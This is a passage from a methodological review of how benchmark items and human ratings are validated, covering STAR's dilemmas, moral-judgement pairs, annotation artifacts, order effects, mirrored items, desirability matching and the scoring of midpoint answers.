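| Etiquette | 22 | 2.7–2.8 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Aesthetics | 24 | 2.7–2.8 | 0.0 | 22 |
| Evidence | 24 | 2.7–2.8 | 0.5 | 24 |

Raters clearly separated the moral pairs from the rest, but did less well with the prudence pairs. Many of the prudence pairs contrasted good and bad reasons for choosing something, and raters saw them partly as a matter of evidence, giving them a mean rating of 0.9 on that standard. Raters also agreed less about prudence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577) than about morality (0.883). The set is therefore well suited to comparing moral with non-moral judgement, but not to comparing prudence with evidence.

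Crowdworkers who score several concepts in a row may not keep them apart. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) asked ten workers to judge each of 180 political statements. The workers gave an overall truthfulness score, then scored seven aspects of truthfulness, including correctness, neutrality and precision, on a five-point scale. They agreed very little with one another (alpha between 0.02 and 0.08). Yet for the American statements, average correctness scores correlated 0.86 with average overall truthfulness scores.

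Soprano and colleagues argue that the seven aspects capture independent information. Some of the correlations were much lower, and only 12% of workers gave every aspect the same score. But ratings that are mostly noise correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing, so the low correlations are poor evidence that workers told the aspects apart.

The correlation of 0.86 is suspiciously high. If one rating has a reliability of r, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 10r / (1 + 9r). Treating the highest reported alpha, 0.08, as r gives about 0.47. Two averages this unreliable could correlate at most about 0.47 if their errors were unrelated, so the errors were probably shared. Most likely, each worker formed one general impression of a statement and used it to answer both questions, which psychologists call a halo effect.

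The timings also suggest a halo effect. Workers took 85 seconds on average to give the overall score, including finding a web page to support it. The times reported for the seven aspects rise by about a second per question, from 3 seconds for the first to 9.4 for the last. These may be running totals, in which case workers spent only about a second on each aspect after the first. Designers can avoid halo effects by having different people score different concepts.

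Researchers can also deliberately vary one concept and check whether ratings of the other stay the same. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* uses this test on displacement (comfort in place of help) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It collected 320 replies from eight models to 40 scenarios that varied in task complexity and in how much social pressure the user applied. As judged by a language model, extra pressure raised the rate of sycophancy by 66 percentage points in simple tasks and 49 in complex ones, but raised displacement by at most 2.5.

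Two human raters then scored the 80 replies to complex tasks with little pressure. They found 28 sycophantic replies and six displaced ones, with three in both groups. Sycophancy and displacement are clearly not the same thing, because 25 replies flattered the user and still helped. But six displaced replies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Under high pressure, the model's scores for the two concepts correlated at 0.49 in one kind of task and 0.37 in the other, so how well the concepts separate depends partly on the items.

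### How STAR built its dilemmas

For STAR, Taubenfeld and colleagues started with 332 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They removed duplicates and filler questions, leaving 260. A language model then either turned each statement into advice or marked it as unusable. The team reviewed all 260 results and kept 155. They dropped statements about reflexes (sweating when anxious), abilities (telling when people are lying) and things that happen to someone (being taken advantage of).

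This step removed 40% of the statements. It was reasonable, because some statements, such as those about sweating, can't be turned into advice a chatbot could give, but it narrows what the benchmark measures. A model's empathy score in STAR reflects only what it recommends, whereas a person's score on an empathy questionnaire may partly reflect how well they read other people.

A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each of the 155 statements, or 2,480 in total. It was prompted to write some that favoured the action matching the statement, some that favoured the opposite, and some that were balanced, so that the set would include both clear and difficult cases. The three raters then checked that each dilemma posed a genuine choice, that its two actions gave opposite evidence about the statement, and that the action labelled as matching the statement did match it. Dilemmas were removed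 if even one rater objected, which left 2,262.

The instructions did not identify which action the designers intended to support the statement, so raters had to judge this for themselves. In effect, they did a small blind sort of the two actions within each dilemma, but they did not sort the dilemmas by trait.

### Mismatch controls

A high pass rate could mean that the dilemmas are good or that the raters approve whatever they see. To find out which, Taubenfeld and colleagues ran a mismatch control in which they shuffled the statements for 100 dilemmas, so that each dilemma appeared with a statement written for a different one. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. The team read the remaining 13% and concluded that the raters had been right to accept them, because the new statements were similar enough to the originals to fit.

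The control rules out raters who approve everything, but it's less clear how well the raters recognised the mismatches. If they never used the "not applicable" option and picked one of the two actions at random when a statement was irrelevant, all three raters would pick the designated action one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). The unanimity rule would reject the other 87.5%, almost exactly the rate the team found.

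The team read the accepted dilemmas and found that they made sense, which counts against random guessing, since guessing would have let through some that did not. But the team knew that the raters had accepted these dilemmas, which may have made it easier to see a connection between the actions and the statement. The share of "not applicable" answers would be better evidence, because raters were told to give that answer when the actions have no bearing on the statement.

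Even a perfect result would not show that raters can separate two closely related traits, because a random swap usually changes the topic as well as the trait. In one STAR dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes. A rater who saw this dilemma next to a statement about imagining other people's feelings could reject the match without knowing how impulsiveness differs from assertiveness.

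In another dilemma, a colleague is spreading lies about the user, who feels a strong urge to confront them immediately. Doing so would be assertive, but it could also be impulsive. The questionnaires have the same overlap, since they count being quick to express an opinion towards assertiveness and speaking without considering the consequences towards impulsiveness. A rater could reasonably approve pairing the dilemma with either statement, so the benchmark might treat the same advice as a sign of assertiveness in one item and impulsiveness in another.

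In a summary for Google Research, Taubenfeld and colleagues say the raters checked that the dilemmas faithfully capture the behavioural markers being tested. The check supports the narrower claim that each dilemma fits the statement it came from. To test whether a dilemma fits only its intended trait, the team could pair it with a statement from the most similar other trait. If raters accepted many of these pairs, the problem would be in the dilemmas or the traits, not the raters.

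### Auditing the raters

Mistakes that arise naturally are often harder to notice than deliberate mismatches. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, built an early benchmark from situations studied in game theory. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each gains by defecting, at the other's expense, whatever the other does. A small change to these incentives produces a different game. For instance, if each side prefers to cooperate when the other does, the situation may be a stag hunt.

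The researchers first paid crowdworkers to write scenarios, but rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas. Many of the rejected scenarios were actually stag hunts or other related games. The writers had trouble telling similar categories apart, even though the instructions asked them to explain how their scenario met each condition.

Next, the researchers had a GPT-3 model write 1,200 scenarios, 400 for each of three types: sharing something, punishing someone who broke an agreement, and the prisoner's dilemma. They hired three contractors for 60 hours each to check the scenarios. The contractors answered yes-or-no questions about each property a scenario needed, rather than judging it as a whole. The researchers rejected a scenario if at least two contractors found that it failed at least one question. Separate questions make it easier to find out why scenarios failed. In 48% of the sharing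 scenarios, for example, the person offering to split something had no authority to do so.

To audit the contractors, the researchers answered the same questions for 20 scenarios of each type. They called a scenario a false positive if any of their answers differed from the contractors' majority answer. The rate was 28% for sharing, 30% for punishment and 85% for the prisoner's dilemma, even though the researchers had given each contractor feedback throughout the work. This measure is strict, since one disputed answer is enough, and the samples were small. Still, the contractors' approval was not good evidence that a scenario was a prisoner's dilemma.

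In a separate comparison on 30 punishment scenarios, the contractors' majority rejected two of the four scenarios that researchers found faulty on one group of questions, and four of the six on another. These numbers are too small to give a precise rate, but they are less encouraging than the 87% rejection of shuffled items in STAR.

An audit's result also depends on the auditor. When a different member of the team supplied the reference answers for another set of sharing scenarios, the false positive rate was 7%, or one in 15. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to the small samples and the change of auditor. Having two experts audit the same items independently would be safer.

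The model that wrote these scenarios is long out of date. Current models would make fewer crude mistakes, but the raters' job may not be easier, because the remaining mistakes would probably be subtler.

### How acceptance rules change a benchmark

An acceptance rule turns several ratings into a decision to keep or drop an item. The table shows how often an item would pass each of three rules, assuming raters judge it independently.

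| Chance that one rater confirms the item | All three must confirm | Two of three | Four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 91% | over 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% | 53% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 19% |

STAR's rule is the strictest of the three. It discards some good dilemmas, but that matters little when a language model can write more. It also removes dilemmas whose connection to the statement is debatable, so STAR's findings about human disagreement apply to cases in which people disagree about what to do but agree about what each action would show.

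Liga and colleagues set their rule for keeping a pair before collecting any ratings. At least two-thirds of the raters, which meant four of the five, had to choose the intended version as better. At least four also had to identify the intended kind of standard (moral, non-moral or none). The median moral rating had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for all others. They also dropped any pair that most raters flagged as unclear or that had missing answers to the main questions.

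They kept 227 of the 242 pairs: 80 of 89 moral pairs, 107 of 113 pairs about other standards, and all 40 descriptive pairs. In each of the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed about as relevant as the intended one. The rule did not require raters to identify the correct non-moral standard, which is why prudence pairs that looked like questions of evidence stayed in.

Dropping mixed cases makes the comparison cleaner, but real moral decisions often involve self-interest or manners as well. The researchers therefore also defined two smaller sets to check their results. The strict subset has 170 pairs for which all five raters agreed on both the better version and the kind of standard. The clean-contrast subset has 210 pairs with a median rating of at least 2 on the intended standard and at most 1 on every other standard. A finding that appeared in the full set but not in the strict subset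 might be due to the borderline pairs.

Acceptance rules can also change the balance between categories. Punishment scenarios made up a third of those Chan and colleagues generated but 54% of those that passed, because the acceptance rate was 74% for punishment, 29% for sharing and 34% for the prisoner's dilemma. An average over the accepted scenarios would mostly reflect how models handle punishment, although the researchers avoided this by reporting the games separately. Liga and colleagues set a minimum number of pairs for each category in advance. When too few prudence pairs passed, they had the same raters judge 17 more from a reserve.

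Designers should not use the ratings that selected the items as their only evidence that those items are good, because some weak items pass by luck. In the table, an item that only half of raters would confirm has a 19% chance of passing the four-of-five rule. New raters would probably be less favourable to the selected items than the original raters were. This difference should be small for the moral-judgement pairs, since only 15 of 242 failed, but it could be large when a rule rejects most items.

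### Do lay raters rely on surface cues?

Raters may sort items correctly without understanding the categories. They might call a user distressed because the message contains the word "scared", or call a reply helpful because it has a numbered list. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* acknowledges that its Prolific workers were not experts in the scenarios' subjects and may have read the scenarios superficially.

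A disagreement between its designers illustrates the risk. One, a physician, thought a training plan that ignored a patient's diabetes had failed completely because following it could cause harm. The other, with a background in behavioural science, gave it partial credit for its practical steps. They settled this by capping the score for advice that ignores a hard fact. A layperson who didn't know why the diabetes mattered could easily have given the plan full marks.

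The designers support their categories with answers to a question that avoided their own terminology: "Did the chatbot prioritise being nice over being useful?" The two workers gave the same answer for 90% of the 191 replies (kappa about 0.75). Each worker's answers also correlated with whether a reply counted as displaced, at 0.67 and 0.62. But both workers had studied the definition of displacement and four worked examples, passed a comprehension check, and scored each reply for displacement in the same survey. Asking people who had never seen the definition would be a better test.

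The moral-judgement pairs have a related weakness, because the categories differ in topic as well as in the standard that applies. Given five examples, a one-billion-parameter model, among the smallest in the study, identified the raters' standard for 84% of the phrases. The phrases came only from pairs whose standard the raters had confirmed, which were probably the easiest. This suggests that topic and wording might be enough to get most of the answers right, though it doesn't prove that the raters relied on them.

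To control for topic, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 sets of matched items that share a scenario and verb and differ only in who bears the consequences. An item is moral if the harm falls on someone else and, in most sets, prudential if it falls on oneself. The researchers had language models check these items, after first comparing the models with the human raters. Both versions passed in 23 of the 35 sets. This pass rate is much lower than the rate for the original pairs, which may mean that the standards are harder to separate when the topic is the same. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because matched items are also harder to write and the judges were different.

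The objection seems strongest when a category depends on logic or background knowledge. The contractors who checked prisoner's dilemmas had most trouble judging whether the explanations of each side's incentives made sense. A story can mention cooperating and defecting but describe a different game. The objection is weaker when readers can see the category in the text. If a user writes that they are frightened, noticing that word is a good way to recognise distress.

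### What would settle the question

For STAR, a fairly small study could show whether raters separate the four traits. New raters would see a sample of the accepted dilemmas without the statements. They would say which trait each choice was mainly about, with "more than one" and "none" as options. The team would publish the full confusion matrix and the results for each dilemma.

Some of the dilemmas should come in matched versions. Some versions would change the trait but keep nearly the same story. For example, a user who wants to confront a colleague has thought about it for a week in one version and heard the rumour a minute ago in the other. Other versions would keep the trait but change the topic and wording. If raters understand the traits, their answers should differ between versions of the first kind but not the second. If they rely on surface cues, the opposite should happen.

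Experts would also need to audit some of the dilemmas that the original raters rejected, since checking only the accepted ones can't show how many good dilemmas the rule excluded.

How much confusion is tolerable depends on what the benchmark compares. Suppose designers group replies by the ratings in the first confusion matrix above, and a model's true scores on empathetic and polite replies differ by 20 points. Only 71% of the replies rated "empathetic" are empathetic, and 79% of those rated "polite" are polite. If the rating errors are unrelated to the model's scores, the gap between the two groups will be about 10 points. If clearer descriptions and better items don't reduce the confusion, the designers should merge the two categories.

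## Does an item have a preferred answer built in?

A preferred answer is an option that people or models favour regardless of their level of the construct being measured. In the exam dilemma, for example, raters can recognise the empathetic action but choose it because the alternative is worded rudely. Scores on an item with a preferred answer are therefore weaker evidence of empathy than they appear.

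The choice rate alone doesn't show whether an item has a preferred answer built in. If 95% of raters would help the friend, the wording may have pushed them toward that answer, or nearly everyone may think helping is right. Designers can find out which by changing the item or by showing people only part of it.

### What pulls people towards an option

The table lists five common sources of pull, with a check for each.

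| Source of pull | Example in the exam dilemma | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The option sounds more virtuous | "Be there for your friend" against "put yourself first" | Have people rate how desirable each option sounds, then pair options with similar ratings |
| It is longer or better written | Helping gets two polished sentences and sleeping gets four words | Show the options without the scenario, then even out their length and style |
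| It comes first | Helping is always option A | Swap the order for half the raters |
| It agrees with the question's wording | "Should I help my friend?" invites a yes | Ask half the raters "Should I go to bed?" |
| It has a better practical outcome | The friend will fail without help, and the user has finished revising | Write a mirrored item in which the user has more to lose |

Desirability ratings should come from people who have not answered the dilemmas, since someone who has just chosen to help will probably find reasons to rate helping highly. These raters should also rate the options before reading the scenario. Once they know that the friend will fail, they may rate the consequences instead of the wording.

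Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, classified answers by desirability before testing language models that simulate respondents to an American election survey. For a question on government help with health insurance, "increase" was the desirable answer, "decrease" the undesirable one and "no change" the safe one. On every item with a clear direction, the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so evening out desirability on these items might remove some of the political difference that the survey is meant to record.

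Good writing can raise ratings of unrelated qualities. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (*ACORN*, 2024) collected crowd ratings of 3,500 short explanations and noted that well-written ones typically score highly on everything else too. They had a language model polish 500 of the explanations without improving the content, so that good writing would be a less reliable sign of a good explanation. A designer could also compare ratings of the original and polished versions. If raters judge the polished version more factual, their factuality ratings partly reflect the quality of the writing.

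Layout may have a similar effect. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), 420 Prolific workers compared answers that people and a language model had written from search results. Each topic had six answers, which the researchers graded from 1 to 6 by how they ranked in the comparisons. Bulleted lists averaged 4.1 for overall quality, essays 3.4 and news-style answers 3.1. Lists did best whether a person or the model had written them.

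Workers also rated the human-written lists as covering more aspects of the topic (3.5, against 2.9 for essays and 2.8 for news), even though the lists cited the fewest sources (4.4 on average). Lists may simply look more comprehensive, though the number of sources is only a rough guide to coverage.

### Showing the options without the scenario

If someone can pick the intended answer without reading the scenario, the options contain a clue. This test became well known through work on natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied items for which crowdworkers had read a sentence and then written one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. A simple text classifier given only a new sentence identified its type 67% of the time, compared with 34% from always guessing the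 most common type. On a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 52–54%.

To write a false sentence, the crowdworkers often used words such as "nobody" or "never". To write one that might be true, they added a detail, which made it longer. For a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions, which included an example describing two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors".

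The clues probably inflated models' scores at the time. The best of three models got 86.5% of all items right, but only 72.7% of those that the simple classifier had missed. Some of that drop may have occurred because items without an obvious clue were also harder in other ways. Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences that language models had written for the same task.

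More recent models can score well above chance without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a set of ten-option questions about images when neither the image nor the question was shown.

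A model can sometimes answer correctly by working out the missing question, so a correct answer does not always mean that the item is faulty. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the models' written reasoning on the science questions. When a model tried to guess the missing question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although it passed several checks in this study.

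In other cases the clue was superficial. One question was about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

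*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction by flagging an item only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. It flagged 21% of the items in one of the 12 benchmarks audited. The language model that compares the two questions agreed with human judgements 82% of the time (kappa 0.61), so a person should read the flagged items before anyone deletes them. Repairs also need checking. In one well-known benchmark, a language model wrote extra options meant to be wrong. These lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible and others were correct.

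An advice dilemma has no correct answer to guess, but designers can still compare how often people choose each option with and without the scenario. Suppose 80% of people choose "help your friend for an hour" over "ignore your friend and go to bed" without the scenario, and 82% choose it with the scenario. The scenario has made almost no difference. The wording may be at fault, or empathetic people may prefer to help a friend even when they know nothing about the situation. To find out which, the designers would need to repeat the test with more neutral options.

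### Swapping the order

Randomising the order of the options takes almost no effort, and it makes a preference for the first one roughly cancel out across raters. Designers can also use it to measure that preference. Gienapp and colleagues showed workers 377 pairs of answers in both orders, with five workers judging each order. If workers favoured whichever answer came first, those who saw the same order should agree with each other more than with those who saw the reverse.

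Average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18 in one order, 0.20 in the other and 0.18 for both together. It was 0.19 in the first half of the questionnaire and 0.20 in the second, so there was no sign that practice or tiredness affected it. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that the judgements are robust to order.

The results make a large order effect unlikely, but this test could easily miss a moderate one. If workers had only two options and tended to pick the first answer 60% of the time, the separate figures would exceed the pooled figure by only about 0.01 when agreement is this low. With a 70% tendency, the gap would be about 0.05. Counting how often the first answer won would be a more sensitive test. The study has ten judgements per question on each of the 377 pairs, so even a rate of 55% should be detectable.

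The same swap can expose an inconsistent automated judge. When Gienapp and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs in both orders, agreement between its two sets of judgments ranged from 0.38 on depth of coverage to 0.82 on consistency of style, whereas a judge unaffected by order would score close to 1.

### Mirrored items

Deleting the items that contain a clue can create a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every false sentence that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in the other two types, so a model could use it to rule out "false". They suggest balancing clues across the answers instead.

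*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) added mirrored items to a test of everyday cause and effect. One item says that a woman hummed to herself and asks whether this was because she was in a good mood or because she was nervous. The mirrored item has the same options, but the woman trembled, so the other answer is right. A model that favours "she was in a good mood" whatever the woman did gets one item right and the other wrong.

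A model that saw only the options scored 59.6%, when chance was 50%, so the researchers wrote a mirrored version of all 500 training items. Part of the clue was how often the word "a" appeared in right and wrong answers. BERT, an early language model, trained on the original items, got 83.9% of the test items right when the options contained such clues and 71.9% when they did not. After training on the same number of items, half of them mirrored, it scored 76.8% and 72.8%. With all 1,000 original and mirrored items, the gap almost disappeared (74.7% and 74.4%).

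Raters need to check mirrored items separately. Majority votes of three crowdworkers were right on all 100 of the original items they tried and on 97 of 100 items from the balanced set. Agreement between the crowdworkers (kappa) fell from 0.97 to 0.80, and the researchers acknowledge that some mirrored items are tricky at first glance.

For an advice dilemma, designers can keep the scenario and reverse which option the wording favours. The original options might be "help your friend for an hour" and "ignore your friend and go to bed". The mirrored options could be "lose an hour's sleep doing your friend's work" and "get the rest you need". Suppose 80% of raters choose to help in the original version and 50% in the mirrored one. We can use these rates to estimate how many would help if the wording were neutral.

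The odds of a choice are the chance that someone makes it divided by the chance that they don't, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 50% to odds of 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Let *t* be the contribution of the trait contrast, here helping against not helping, and *b* the pull of the wording:

t + b = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

t − b = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

Adding the equations gives 2t = 1.39, so t and b are each about 0.69. Without the pull, the log-odds would be 0.69, which means odds of 2 and a choice rate of 67%. A plain average of the two rates is close, at 65%. But for rates of 98% and 50%, the average is 74% and the log-odds estimate is 88%, so the choice of method matters more when an item is lopsided.

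The calculation assumes that the trait and the pull add together in log-odds, that the pull is equally strong in both versions, and that nothing else about the choice differs between them. The phrase "doing your friend's work" might break that last assumption by making helping seem like cheating. The calculation also assumes that similar people answer each version, preferably without having seen the other.

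How people respond to wording also matters. If 30% of raters always pick the nicer-sounding option and the rest ignore the wording, the rates are also 80% and 50%, but 71% of the raters who ignore the wording would help. Designers can test the assumptions by writing a third, neutral version and checking whether its choice rate is close to the prediction.

The estimate for a single item is also very imprecise unless many people rate that item. With ten people answering each version, the 95% interval around 67% runs from about 43% to 84%. With 100 people per version, it runs from about 59% to 73%. For most benchmarks, estimating the average pull over many items would work better.

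Reversing a question's meaning has worked less consistently with language models. Chapala and colleagues tried it on some survey questions to see whether simulated respondents would give answers closer to human ones, and the results were mixed. Neutral, third-person wording helped for two of the three models. Most of these average improvements did not hold up when the researchers treated the ten survey items as a sample from a larger set, which is another reason to test a correction on many items.

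### Matching options on desirability

Designers can try to write options that are equally attractive, instead of measuring the pull of the preferred answer and subtracting it. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested this with a personality questionnaire for language models. It covers the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). Models, like people, tend to rate themselves too favourably on such questionnaires.

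To measure how desirable each statement was, the researchers first asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 100 statements from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable) for an adult, using instructions from studies of human raters. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings for each statement. To check whether people would agree, they had the same models rate 100 personality adjectives that large groups of people had already rated. Both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ratings. This is good evidence that the models' ratings reflect what people find desirable, although the check used single adjectives rather than the statements themselves.

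The researchers then dropped two statements about voting and used an optimisation program to choose 30 pairs from the remaining 98. The two statements in a pair had to concern different traits, and no statement could appear twice. Each trait had to appear 12 times, and each combination of two traits three times. The program first minimised the largest difference in desirability within any pair. It then minimised the sum of the squared differences without exceeding that maximum.

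The items in a pair differed by at most 0.18 points, and by 0.03 on average. For example, "Respect others" was paired with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02). A respondent who wants to look good gains nothing by choosing one item in a pair over the other.

Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known levels of each trait. In one format, they rated each of the 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. In the other, they rated which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much, with a midpoint for "about the same". They completed each format twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to make the best possible impression.

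The researchers estimated trait scores with a statistical model that treats each choice as the difference between the strengths of two statements. Counting the choices would not give usable scores, because every point for one trait would be a point lost for another. The researchers measured socially desirable responding as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change.

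With separate ratings, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with only four with matched pairs. The scores in the other 41 may still have shifted, because with 50 invented people and a correction for the number of comparisons, a shift smaller than about half a standard deviation would not have counted as significant. The shift shrank for every model, usually to less than half a standard deviation, though it remained noticeable for some.

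However, matched pairs gave a less accurate picture of the people the models were playing. Correlations between intended and estimated trait levels were generally lower, though most models stayed at or above 0.50, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. The loss is still serious if the aim is to describe individuals, because at a correlation of 0.50 the two sets of scores share only a quarter of their variation. Part of the loss may come from collecting 30 answers instead of 60.

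The study included no unmatched pairs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from matching and how much from making the models compare two statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings and also took the test, so the pairs they saw were matched using their own ratings. The other seven models supplied no ratings. Okada and colleagues warn that desirability varies between cultures and advise designers to collect new ratings for a new setting.

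Making options equally admirable is harder in advice dilemmas than in the questionnaire, which pairs statements about different traits. A dilemma about empathy contrasts an empathetic action with a detached one, and most people probably think empathy is better. A designer could make detachment sound just as good by describing it as respect for the friend's independence, but it might then no longer be detachment. It seems safer to match the options' tone, length and level of detail without trying to make them equally admirable.

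### When an item should have a preferred answer

Some benchmarks need items with an answer that people clearly prefer. An item that splits people evenly cannot test whether a chatbot gives advice that nearly everyone would endorse. STAR found that strong models' answers sometimes differ from those preferred by a large majority of raters, a finding that depends on including items where most raters prefer the same answer. Its requirement that each dilemma pose a genuine choice does not exclude such items.

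Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) deliberately built a preferred direction into their items in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They tested whether a model treats people differently by age, race or gender in decisions such as those on loans, visas and job offers. A language model wrote the questions, with blanks for these personal details. "Yes" always had to be the good outcome for the person, and the case was supposed to lean towards "yes" while including some reasons against it. The team kept 70 of 96 questions and removed those with faults, including any in which "yes" was not clearly good for someone, such as whether to issue a weather warning.

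Three raters then judged each of 135 completed questions on whether "yes" was the more positive outcome for the person, and their average agreement was 4.83 out of 5. The sample came from only 29 of the 70 templates, but a score this high leaves little doubt that the favourable answer was clear in those.

The fixed direction makes the results interpretable. If "yes" were good in half the questions and bad in the other half, a model that favoured one group would answer "yes" for that group more often when "yes" was good and less often when it was bad, so the differences could cancel out in the average.

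The lean towards "yes" does little harm to Tamkin and colleagues' score. They take the log-odds of "yes" for one group and subtract the log-odds for a 60-year-old white man in the same situation, so the lean cancels out if it adds the same amount to both. A score of 1.0 could mean a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98% on a question that leans heavily towards "yes". Ten human raters would be too few to detect the second rise, but the researchers could measure it because they read the model's probability of "yes" directly.

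A pull is less likely to cancel out when a benchmark compares people with models, since they may respond to it differently. In the earlier example, the trait and the wording each contribute 0.69. If the wording influences people but not a model, 80% of people will choose to help, but the model will do so in only 67% of its answers. The benchmark would report a 13-point gap in empathy, although the trait contributes equally to both.

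Whether a preference contaminates an item depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. A preference for the first option, or for the one without a rude word, is irrelevant to nearly any construct, and it should disappear when designers swap the order or rewrite the options. A preference that belongs to the construct should remain after those changes but vary with the relevant facts. If people want to help a friend because the friend is desperate, fewer should choose to help when the friend is only slightly worried.

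The same preference can be a valid part of one rating and bias another, depending on what the rating is meant to measure. Gienapp and colleagues asked workers which answer was easier to follow, so workers could reasonably prefer bulleted lists. It would be a problem if they also judged lists to be more correct because of their layout. In STAR, people choose which action is preferable overall, so they should consider the user's need for sleep before an exam. But if most of them choose sleep for that reason and a model recommends helping, the gap comes from how the consequences are weighed and is poor evidence that the model is more empathetic.

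## How abstentions and midpoint answers change measured accuracy

Some raters choose the midpoint of a scale, which often reads "neither agree nor disagree". Others abstain by choosing "don't know" or "not applicable", or by skipping the item. Designers have to decide how to treat these responses before they can calculate accuracy.

Suppose ten crowdworkers each judge ten chatbot replies that were written to be empathetic. Of the 100 ratings, 60 are "empathetic", which matches the intended label, and 20 are "detached". Another 15 are "neither empathetic nor detached", and 5 are "can't tell". The designers could report an accuracy of 60%, 70% or 75%, depending on whether they count the last 20 ratings as wrong, give them half credit or exclude them.

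### What a non-answer can mean

"Non-answer" is a convenient term for both midpoints and abstentions, but it is imprecise because a midpoint can be a perfectly good answer. The table lists six things a rater might mean by a non-answer.

| Meaning | What the rater might be thinking | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | The reply is about as warm as it is cold | Keep the rating as an answer |
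| Indifference | I don't care how this reply sounds | Treat the rating as missing |
| Ignorance | I don't know enough about the user's illness to judge | Ask someone who does |
| "It depends" | This is empathetic if the user wants comfort, but not if they want a solution | Add the missing detail to the item |
| Flawed item | The reply stops halfway through a sentence | Repair or drop the item |
| Reluctance | It sounds cold, but I don't want to seem harsh | Reassure raters that no honest answer will cost them money |

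People use the midpoint of a rating scale to mean different things. *Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) describes a study that asked people what the midpoint meant to them. The most common interpretations were "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure" and "neutral". People also chose the midpoint of a five-point scale more often than a separate "no opinion" option next to a four-point scale, so the two are not interchangeable.

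Badly written items can also draw more midpoint answers. *What Are They Answering?*, a short note on questionnaire design, describes a questionnaire in which more complicated questions got more neutral answers. One example was a long statement about whether a manager works well with people of a different gender, ethnic background or lifestyle. This is an informal observation about one questionnaire, but it is a good reason to reread any item with an unusual number of midpoint answers.

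Even on a single questionnaire, a midpoint may not always represent a middle position. *Scoring Neutral or Unsure on an identity development instrument for higher education* (DeMars, 2004) found that whether students who chose "neutral" or "unsure" were at a low or a middle level of development depended on the subscale, and sometimes on the item. The Job Descriptive Index, a job satisfaction questionnaire, gives 3 points for a satisfied answer, 0 for a dissatisfied one and only 1 for a question mark, because people who choose the question mark tend to be closer to the dissatisfied group.

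*Rating Scales in Survey Research* notes that neutral answers have no settled scoring method, so researchers must choose one deliberately. That choice is easier if the response options separate the likely meanings of a neutral answer. For example, STAR asked people which of two actions was preferable and let them answer "about the same" if neither was better, or "not applicable" if the message contained no real choice between the two.

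### Scoring policies

Let M be the number of ratings that match the intended label, O the number that oppose it, N the number of midpoint answers, A the number of abstentions and T the total. Coverage is the share of all responses that count towards accuracy.

| Policy | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count non-answers as wrong | M / T | 60% |
| Exclude them and report coverage | M / (M + O), with coverage (M + O) / T | 75% at 80% coverage |
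| Give half credit | (M + (N + A) / 2) / T | 70% |
| Keep separate categories | M / T, O / T, N / T and A / T | 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% |
| Forbid non-answers (forced choice) | Matching ratings / T, from a new round with only two options | Unknown without new ratings |

The designers can score midpoints and abstentions by different rules. If they exclude abstentions, accuracy is (60 + 7.5) / 95, or 71%, when midpoints get half credit and 60 / 95, or 63%, when midpoints count as wrong.

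Designers can also report the lowest and highest accuracy possible if every non-answer became a definite answer. The lower bound is M / T and the upper bound is (M + N + A) / T, here 60% and 80%. These bounds assume that the other 80 ratings would stay the same, and they leave out sampling error, which would widen the range.

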